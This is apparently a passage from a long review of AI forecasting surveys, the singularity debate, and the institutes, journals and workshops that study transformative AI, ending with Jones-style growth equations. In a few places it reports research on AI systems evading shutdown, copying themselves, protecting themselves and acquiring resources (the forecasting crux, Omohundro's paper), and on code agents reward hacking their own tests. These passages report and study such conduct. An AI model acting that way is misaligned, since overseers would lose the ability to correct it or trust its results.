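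Ben Goertzel had helped found that conference series, and few people who think general AI is impossible attend meetings about it. The answers were very different at a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years of AI. There, 41 per cent of those polled said that computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said that doing so would take more than fifty years.

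For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled the participants of two sets of conferences, the members of a Greek AI society and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were around 2040 to 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance.

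Selection was still a problem. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and that about 68 per cent of the replies came from conferences the pollsters had organised. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that people who find the topic important are more likely to answer. Even MIRI, whose mission assumed that advanced AI was coming, told its readers that most such surveys were not very helpful because their sampling bias was so strong.

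Comparing the groups gives an estimate of the size of the bias. The conference-goers interested in general AI gave a median of 2040, and the most cited authors gave 2050. The ten-year difference is noticeable, but both medians fall within this century. The most cited authors may also have been a selected group, since only 29 of the hundred replied.

Grace reduced the problem by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues, rather than surveying conference audiences. She has run the survey four times, and the table shows the median or aggregate year for even odds from each.

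| Survey | People approached | Replies used | What had to arrive | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and the Goertzels, 2009 | Attendees of a conference on general AI | 21 | Nobel-quality research | 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Conference participants, a Greek society, most cited authors | 170 (31% response) | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 |
| Grace, 2016 | Authors at two venues | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
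| Grace, 2022 | Authors at two venues | 738 (17%) | Same | 2059 |
| Grace, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Same | 2047 |
| Grace, 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 (10%) | Same | 2042 |

Respondents in the first two rows were forecasting an easier target than those in the other rows, so their earlier dates do not show that they were more optimistic. The Grace rows are easier to compare with one another because nearly all the questions stayed the same, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains.

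Grace's sample is much broader, but the response rate has halved since 2016. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace's team tried to prevent this by revealing little about the subject in the invitation and paying participants. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace blamed some misunderstandings about the survey on earlier descriptions of its methods that were too brief.

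Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest edition's results, reports that Grace's team sent 19,874 invitations and that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. This could make the forecast dates too late, while the loss of unconcerned researchers could make them too early, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Grace's team also collected the answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so they mainly recorded what researchers had believed before nearly two years of rapid progress.

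### Two wordings, two centuries

There is a larger difficulty than sampling. Grace asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when this would be true of every *occupation*. She told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

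In 2023, according to DailyAI, respondents gave even odds that machines could do all tasks by 2047 but all occupations only by 2116, 69 years later. In 2024 the two dates were 2042 and 2098. AI Impacts noted that the two questions had "always" produced very different answers and that individual respondents also disagreed a lot. In the commentary *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi introduced the 2023 results as full of contradictions.

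Grace's team has no firm explanation, but the order of the questions may have mattered. Those asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then name the one that machines would take over last. A person who has just pictured a surgeon may find full automation harder to imagine than someone who reads the phrase "every task". If so, many respondents had no settled forecast and made one up from whatever the question brought to mind.

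Analysing the survey answers also adds some uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment. Suppose three people put the chance of human-level AI by 2045 at 90, 40 and 30 per cent. The average is 53 per cent, so an analyst who averages the curves will report that the chance reaches 50 per cent before 2045, even though two of the three people think human-level AI will probably not have arrived by then.

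A single date from these surveys is therefore close to worthless as a forecast. The change between editions is more informative, because a fixed wording should distort each edition in a similar way. Between 2022 and 2024 the date for all tasks moved 17 years earlier and the date for all occupations 66 years earlier. In Grace's surveys the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If AI were always twenty years away, as Armstrong and Sotala's cynic would expect, the date would instead have moved a year later every year. The shift shows that researchers were reacting to events, but not that they reacted by the right amount.

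### What respondents expected afterwards

Some of the surveys also covered Good's claim about what would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass people in most professions within two years and within thirty years of reaching the human level. The median answers were 10 and 75 per cent. Among the most cited researchers they were 5 and 50 per cent, so the choice of respondents mattered a good deal.

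Both sets of answers are roughly compatible with Chalmers, who allowed decades for this step. They give much less support to the idea of a takeoff within months or days.

In 2016 Grace asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Twelve per cent answered quite likely, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about even, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely. The answers were similar in 2023, when slightly more than half gave the argument at least about even odds.

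Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, cites these surveys as evidence that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse it. The 2016 figures support this, with 29 per cent of respondents on the favourable side. They also show that the idea was never as marginal among researchers as AAAI's 2009 panel suggested. But as with that panel, the respondents' expertise in machine learning is not enough to determine whether each improvement would be harder than the last.

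By October 2026 some researchers thought the process had begun. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. About 26 per cent said that AI systems could already improve themselves recursively, 21 per cent expected this within two years, and 3 per cent said it would never happen. The poll was small and conducted online, and its definition required only that people intervene little while a system helps to build its successor, so a respondent could say yes without expecting each round of improvement to be larger than the last. More than half thought that AGI would need a fundamental discovery, though 22 per cent said that AGI already existed.

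### Sceptics and worriers together

Surveys show that people disagree but not why. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tried a method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results.

The study had 22 participants. Eleven had expertise in AI and were worried about it. The other eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. At the start, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent among the worried participants and 0.1 per cent among the sceptics. The two groups spent weeks reading each other's material, debating, and trying to state the other side's case.

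They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of roughly twenty points by only about one point.

By the end the medians were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. Neither side had moved far towards the other, though the sceptics had spent many hours with the arguments. It is therefore hard to claim that they had not heard the case, as Eden had complained of critics who kept attacking *Terminator*.

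Despite their different headline numbers, the two sides agreed on a good deal. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or a severe decline in population or well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed about how quickly the world changes. The sceptics expected institutions, physical obstacles and human resistance to slow things down, and wanted strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim. The worried group thought it natural to expect a more intelligent species to take over, and thought the sceptics had to explain why that would not happen.

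The institute had picked these people because they disagreed sharply, so the result does not show that ordinary researchers are equally unlikely to change their minds. Many ordinary researchers are closer to the worried group. Portfolio reports that in Grace's 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, although the question had no deadline.

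### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, reach a similar conclusion by reading the arguments instead of questioning the people who make them. They think disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical disputes about the history of technology. They call people who believe it will "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics", and they divide each camp into strong and weak wings. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he considers the outcome inevitable, while Bostrom is a weak one because he considers it probable. Modis is a weak skeptic who accepts long-range curves but prefers a different one. The philosopher Margaret Boden is a strong skeptic who rejects long-range prediction of this kind altogether.

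Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, if only by assumption. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology? Will innovation keep accelerating, continue at a steady pace or stagnate? They hold that none of the answers can be proved scientifically, so knowing how a neural network works does not make someone an authority on these questions. They want historians and others to count as experts too.

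They use this to criticise Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on expert surveys to show that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. If singularity thinking had already spread through the AI community, the respondents may have been repeating Kurzweil, and the surveys would have presented his forecast as independent expert opinion.

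This could well have happened at a conference on general AI, but it is less likely among the thousands of machine-learning authors Grace approached, many of whom had probably never read Kurzweil. The date they gave in 2016 was about twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but Grace had also asked about a much harder target. Singularity thinking may have influenced the early surveys without being the main reason respondents expected human-level AI this century.

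Fisher and Severini are right that the third question divides people who agree on the technical facts, as the adversarial collaboration also suggests, but they treat too much of the dispute as beyond the reach of evidence. They report the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI systems trained on human behaviour will mostly reproduce it and will not surpass human performance. That is a claim about how machines learn, and mathematics has since provided a test. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of recent AI forecasts, the writer Todd (2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October, with no human solutions to copy. Acemoglu's doubts about jobs where success is harder to measure are still open, but further evidence can bear on those too.

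### Scoring the recent forecasts

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He concluded that the general public and the superforecasters had underestimated the pace of progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders said would take six months usually took six to eighteen.

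| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
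| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were too low even though he had been more bullish than most. He blames two mistakes. He had assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly fall back to its old rate, and he had thought in percentage points instead of ratios. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in one period, adding two points per period gives 10 per cent after three more periods, while doubling it each period gives 32 per cent.

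The largest error was in mathematics. The median respondent to Grace's 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at 81 per cent and another quarter at only 30 per cent. Those who gave high odds look better now, though a single event cannot show whether 81 per cent was right.

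The choice of forecasts also affects the results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an online scorecard of the "loudest" public predictions. By August it had settled five of twelve and counted only one as correct, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed, as did one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about the end of radiologists. Todd mostly used the median answers of forecasting panels, whereas the Ledger picked individuals who had attracted attention with bold claims. A reader who followed only the famous predictions could reasonably think that AI was overhyped, even though the typical forecaster was underestimating it.

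The same group did not always give the latest date, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

Careful models could also give dates that were too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, using quantities such as the computing power of the brain, and then calculated when developers could afford it. Her median date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that she was right about the importance of computing power but that her date was about twenty years too late. However, the blog compares her date with newer forecasts rather than with the arrival of AGI, so the gap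 reflects a change of opinion among forecasters and is not yet a measured error.

The failed forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala examined had all been too early, but most of those in Todd's review were too late. Adding a few decades to every date because the first set was early would have made the second set less accurate. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to widen the range in both directions has held up better.

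Todd's results show that AI systems acquired particular skills faster than most people expected. People directed the research and spent far more on computing during the same period, so the results do not establish that the systems had begun to accelerate their own development. He and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

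## Institutes, journals and workshops after the Summits, 2013 to 2026

By the time researchers were seriously checking forecasts, many had stopped using the word "singularity". After 2012 they wrote about "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "AI safety" instead, and set up institutes and workshops under those names.

### A critic who became a funder

The Singularity Institute came under pressure to explain itself before it changed its name. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it, and in 2012 Karnofsky explained publicly why he would not recommend it. He doubted that its main project, a theory of how to give a superintelligent machine safe goals, could work. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory and found no error, he put the chance of disaster from switching on the machine above 90 per cent. He argued that complex plans usually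 fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored the possibility of building general AI as a tool rather than an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent makes the same kind of calculation but then carries out the best action itself. He saw no reason why a general AI could not be a tool, which people could then use to study how to build safe agents. He found the institute's discussions of self-improvement "highly vague", and expected the relevant abilities to appear together with general AI or after it.

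Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered. Some of them have held up better than others. Language models reached the public as tools that answered questions, but companies soon turned them into agents because customers will pay for software that carries out tasks. Karnofsky was more accurate about the order of events, since AI systems became broadly capable while people still directed their development.

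The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after the sale of the Summit. It had promised Singularity University that it would change its name so that nobody would confuse the two organisations, and researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name (MIRI 2013). *The Singularity Wars*, an essay from the time, reported that the university's graduates added to the confusion by saying "I was at Singularity last week", and concluded that it was time to stop using the word. Under its new name, the institute kept its mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

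According to the EA Forum's entry on MIRI, the institute had received almost $15 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell, and Karnofsky was one of its founders. The funding suggests that public criticism did not prevent MIRI from getting support. It also means that a small circle of people both judged the research and funded it. Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis influenced such donors more widely and helped move charitable money from global health towards preventing existential catastrophes.

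MIRI spent most of the next decade on the mathematics of safe AI, then made that work a lower priority. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that researchers were very unlikely to work out how to make AI safe in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would put policy and public communication first, and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

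One reader asked how MIRI hoped to persuade decision-makers when it published its main views as forum posts instead of peer-reviewed articles. Another answered that journals are ten to a hundred times slower than the press. A third pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades, which was plenty of time to publish them in journals. This is true of the basic argument, though a journal would be too slow for comments on the latest model. MIRI has since made some use of academic venues. Its *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter, lists six papers by its governance team for a workshop at that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

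### Oxford and Cambridge

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Unlike the Singularity Institute, it belonged to a university, and its staff published in ordinary journals on subjects including human enhancement, global catastrophes and AI.

In December 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute hosted a conference on the impacts and risks of general AI, alongside that year's meeting of the conference series Ben Goertzel helped found. The philosopher Vincent Müller edited a selection of the papers for a 2014 special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, used Kurzweil's predictions as a case study.

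The contributors disagreed about the danger and the remedy. Steve Omohundro argued that economic and military competition would push developers towards autonomous systems, which would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Miles Brundage argued that programming ethical principles into such systems would probably not be enough to make them safe. András Kornai was more hopeful. The philosopher Alan Gewirth had argued that every rational agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others, and Kornai suggested that a sufficiently rational machine would have to accept this argument if someone could prove it correct. Few philosophers think anyone has, so Kornai's safeguard depends on an unsolved problem in ethics.

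None of the three papers is mainly about whether general AI is possible. That is natural at a conference on its impacts, and it helps to explain the selection effect in Müller and Bostrom's survey, since they polled the participants.

The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff wrote on its website that it had faced growing "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, its home within the university. By their account, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford said it had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of how best to organise research. It acknowledged the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

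The two accounts are compatible, because Oxford did not say what the review had found. In the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, accepted part of the blame, saying that he and his colleagues had put too little effort into university politics and relations with the faculty. Lack of money does not seem to have been the cause, since Open Philanthropy had offered up to about £13.4 million in 2018, much of it conditional on the institute hiring more people. Belonging to a university can give unusual research credibility and protection from donors, but it also allows the university to end that research without publishing its reasons.

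The institute's programme on AI governance had already left, becoming an independent non-profit, GovAI, in 2021. The programme's founder, Allan Dafoe, moved to DeepMind, one of the companies whose technology he studied.

Two centres at Cambridge study broader subjects. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an earlier donor to the Singularity Institute, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Its researchers study pandemics and environmental disasters as well as AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, and studies the effects of both present-day AI and possible future systems. Thorstad lists both centres among the places where the singularity hypothesis has influenced discussion of existential risk. Both cover enough other subjects that their work would still be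 useful if an intelligence explosion turned out to be impossible.

### Publications that kept the word

In 2017 Springer published *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, edited by Victor Callaghan, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong. The subtitle presupposes a journey to manage, and much of the book concerns risks and how to reduce them. The editors included a chapter by Andrew Majot and Yampolskiy on diminishing returns to self-improvement, one of the most serious objections to Good's argument, but left out the printed rebuttals that had made Eden's 2012 volume unusual.

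The journal *Information* came closer to a debate. Robert Logan, a physicist at the University of Toronto, and Adriana Braga, a communication scholar in Rio de Janeiro, wrote a lead article in 2017 arguing that computers will never be smarter than people. They then called for papers that supported or criticised it. The resulting collection, *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020), includes their editorial and 18 articles. Logan wrote or co-wrote four of the articles, and all four took the sceptical side.

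The other sceptics included Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about AI and "the barrier of meaning", her subject at the 2012 Summit. On the other side, Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* answered an essay with nearly the opposite title by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Seth Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence was honest, but warned that companies could profit from spreading it, because doubts about the danger would help them avoid regulation. Leroux and Larivée later accused technology leaders of gaining from warnings about the danger.

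Logan and Braga were less impartial in their editorial than in their call for papers. They wrote that nobody could reach a conclusion while AI was in its infancy, yet they also concluded that AI "by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence". Their evidence was a case from astronomy in 2017, when a detector in Washington State picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars. Software had rejected the signal from a second detector in Louisiana because of a glitch, and a third, in Italy, was poorly placed to observe the event. The physicist Reed Essick checked the Louisiana data by hand and found the signal.

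This example shows why scientists should not rely on a single automated filter, but one filter's mistake does not show what every future machine will be unable to do. The editors had asked their contributors to debate whether superintelligence is worth worrying about, yet they also reprinted a list of ten facts about machine learning whose last item is advice to stop worrying about it.

However, where a scientific paper would describe its materials and methods, they acknowledged that the essays were based largely on each author's opinions.

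In Japan, some advocates present the subject as an academic discipline. Kento Sasano, a social informatician and AI educator, is president of the Japan Society of Singularity Studies. The society defines its field broadly, as the study of how AI will change society, ethics and law, and it wants to help design a desirable future. In 2024 it began publishing a textbook on note, a Japanese blogging platform, with a preface in September and an introductory lesson in November. These teaching materials did not have to pass peer review, so they are weak evidence that an academic discipline exists.

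### Self-improvement as engineering

Meanwhile, researchers who build AI systems began to address recursive self-improvement explicitly. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop on self-improving models in 2025. According to ICLR's *Call for Papers Author Guide*, at least two reviewers read each submission without knowing who wrote it. The suggested topics included when self-improvement is feasible and what limits it, which de Grey had wanted the 2012 volume to cover.

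A larger ICLR workshop followed in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. Its abstract describes recursive self-improvement as moving "from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". The organisers wanted self-improvement loops whose gains could be demonstrated.

In a typical loop, a language model writes many solutions to programming problems, a separate program tests them, and developers train the model on those that pass, then repeat the process. Suppose the model solves 40 per cent of new problems at first, 50 per cent after one round, then 55 and 57. It has improved itself, but by less each round. It has become better at solving programming problems, but not necessarily at designing training methods, which is the kind of skill Good's argument depends on. Such loops work best when a reliable test marks the answers. If the model grades its own work, it may learn to repeat its mistakes with more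 confidence.

The workshop accepted 110 papers. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* shows that the participants took some of these difficulties seriously. One paper is about models that cheat on their own tests ("Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents"), another is about avoiding the decline that can occur when models train on their own output, and a third is titled "Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution". Only a few papers concern the automation of AI research itself. Among the 106 spotlight, poster and short papers, no title mentions an intelligence explosion, superintelligence or the singularity.

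This is a great improvement on the Summits in one respect, because a researcher who says that a loop works has to show results. But researchers now rarely discuss the larger question of whether the gains would continue if a system took over the whole of AI research. Even a hundred papers on loops that improve for a few rounds would not answer it.

The workshop's ICLR page lists Tencent and Meta as sponsors. Six of the nine organisers have company affiliations, including ByteDance, Tencent, Meta and Google DeepMind. Another organiser is Schmidhuber, who invented the "Gödel machines" that Chalmers had discussed. Authors had to disclose who funded their research, but reviewers could see the authors' names, so a famous laboratory may have had an advantage that the 2025 rules would have removed.

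### Life after general AI

Other researchers asked what would happen to society if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were built. On 14 July 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, held a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" in Vancouver, just before ICML began there. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, names Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit as the other organisers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at Duvenaud's university, supported the event. The institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes the participants as a "highly curated mix" from universities, companies, governments and charities.

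The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened by asking whether agents with kinder aims could keep up with "locusts", his term for agents that want only to turn all available resources into copies of themselves. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, then argued from history that competition over technology sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell of GovAI replied in the next talk with a model in which two competing states can settle into a stable situation that preserves their citizens' welfare. His result counters the claim that competition must erode welfare, but it may not hold when many states compete.

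Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested filling the internet with examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that later models would learn from them. This proposal would be easier to test, because a laboratory could train two otherwise identical models, one with these examples and one without, and compare how they behave.

The workshop's organiser was its sharpest critic. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud (2025) wished that he and his colleagues had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He thought that nobody had yet described an especially plausible future in which general AI exists and human interests still count. He also worried that a calm academic meeting would suggest that experts had the matter under control.

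The announcement of a second workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, states two assumptions, that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control it or give it suitable aims. Many of AAAI's panelists in 2009 would have questioned the first, and MIRI questions the second. Studying what follows from an assumption is reasonable, and engineers do it when they plan for a flood that may never come. But readers may mistake a gathering of experts who share an assumption for evidence that it is true. The third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, was somewhat broader. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists a talk by David Krueger on how to pause the development of general AI.

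ICLR's 2026 conference also included the *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, on how scientific research might change. The workshop asked contributors to set aside whether general AI will happen and consider which research would still matter if it did. Its *Call For Papers* welcomed critiques and speculative work, limited papers to four pages, and hid authors' names from reviewers.

Economists used a different format for the workshop on transformative AI that Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson held at Stanford in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* gives authors 20 minutes, a discussant 10 and the audience 20. The discussant has to read the paper and criticise it in front of its author, who can answer at once. Eden's editors had wanted something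 close to this from their printed rebuttals, but those lacked the author's reply. One paper, "The Coasean Singularity?", kept the old word in its title but is about markets in which AI agents bargain for people.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges", including economic growth, income distribution and safety risks. Economists had thus taken up the question of how advanced AI would affect GDP, on which Norvig and Kurzweil disagreed in 2007.

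| Meeting | Declared support | How contributors got in | Openings for critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, Rio de Janeiro, April 2026 | Tencent, Meta | Reviewers who could see authors' names | Papers on how the methods fail |
| Post-AGI science and society, Rio de Janeiro, April 2026 | Sponsors sought for travel grants | Anonymous review of short papers | Critiques welcome, but not on whether general AI will come |
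| Post-AGI equilibria, Vancouver, July 2025 | Schwartz Reisman Institute | Selection by the organisers | One talk rebutted another |
| Economics of transformative AI, Stanford, September 2025 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Microsoft | Invitation | A discussant for every paper |

### Questions, data and disclosure

A few people decide which of these subjects get workshops at the big conferences. ICML chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals for its 2026 meeting. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) explain that they made the selection without outside reviewers, and admit that the final cuts reflected their "personal taste as scientists". At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in their titles. The chairs resisted this fashion to some extent by accepting only a handful of them, but researchers still propose workshops on what they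 are already working on.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, recruited more reviewers, 353 in all, for the workshops it will hold from 11 to 13 December 2026, and gave each proposal to at least two of them (NeurIPS, 2026). The 102 accepted workshops include one on autonomous machine-learning research and one called "AI & Science: Evolution or Extinction?"

Companies influence the evidence more than the programmes. In 2012 nobody had data on an intelligence explosion, so philosophers were at no disadvantage. By 2026 the most relevant facts were how much of the leading developers' research had been handed to AI systems, how much computing power those systems used, and whether the next model arrived sooner as a result. Academics can run small loops on publicly available models, but only the companies have this data, so outsiders depend largely on what the companies choose to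 report about the speed of their research.

Existing disclosure rules mostly cover researchers' interests. NBER publishes statements from its authors, which show that Agrawal owns shares in several technology companies and that industry partly funds the Stanford laboratory Brynjolfsson directs. These statements help readers decide how sceptical to be, but do not help anyone check a company's figures.

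Outside evaluators such as METR can test a model's capabilities if they have access to it, but the results are only indirect evidence of how much the model speeds up its developer's own work. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so state officials may know more about the subject than scholars do.

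## The dispute over growth assumptions, 2010 to 2026

A company's figures on the speed of its research mean little without a model of how better machines lead to still better ones. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute surveyed the models that researchers had proposed. He listed nine meanings of "technological singularity" and noted that hardly anyone defended the most literal one, progress that becomes infinite on a particular date. He valued models more for making researchers state assumptions that a verbal argument can leave out than for their predictions.

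### What Sandberg's survey showed

The models end differently mainly because they assume different kinds of feedback. In Kurzweil's, knowledge speeds up its own growth with the help of computing resources that increase exponentially on their own. The growth rate also rises exponentially, but knowledge stays finite at every date. Sandberg saw no reason why knowledge should not also increase the resources. If it did, he pointed out, Kurzweil's equations would reach infinity on a particular date, as Solomonoff's do. In Hanson's model, growth can speed up even if technical progress does not. Once machines are cheap enough to replace workers rather than just help them, factories can produce new workers on demand, and the economy doubles within months.

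Economists had usually avoided explosive results by choosing equations that exclude them. As an example, Sandberg cites a paper in which Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen called a model plausible only if knowledge neither becomes infinite on some future date nor starts from nothing on some past date. In the simple family of equations they studied, only exponential growth meets both conditions.

Sandberg replied that a model can be useful without holding for ever. Population is a good example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the history of world population with a curve that became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Several later authors found that such curves fitted well, but after about 1970 population grew more slowly than they predicted. When that date came, a little over eight billion people were alive. The curve described a long acceleration fairly well but did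 not indicate how it would end.

Sandberg's firmest conclusion was that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth, and he thought minds that are cheap to copy would have a similar effect. But he found a "notable lack of models" of the intelligence explosion itself. He also warned that people who expect a singularity are more likely to fit their data with a curve that contains one.

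### One equation

Most later work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41 per cent faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, which economists call ideas getting harder to find.

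As long as people do the research, R depends on how many of them there are. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that A measures how efficiently AI software uses computers. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. R then grows in step with A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c·A^(λ+φ)

Everything now depends on whether λ + φ is above or below 1. The table starts from A = 1, with c = 1.

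| Time | λ + φ = 0.5 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The formulas behind the columns are (1 + t/2)², e^t and 1/(1 − t/2)². In the first column, technology keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year. The second is exponential growth. The third is hyperbolic growth, which has no finite value at t = 2. At t = 1 the three columns are still fairly close, so early data may not show which kind of growth is occurring.

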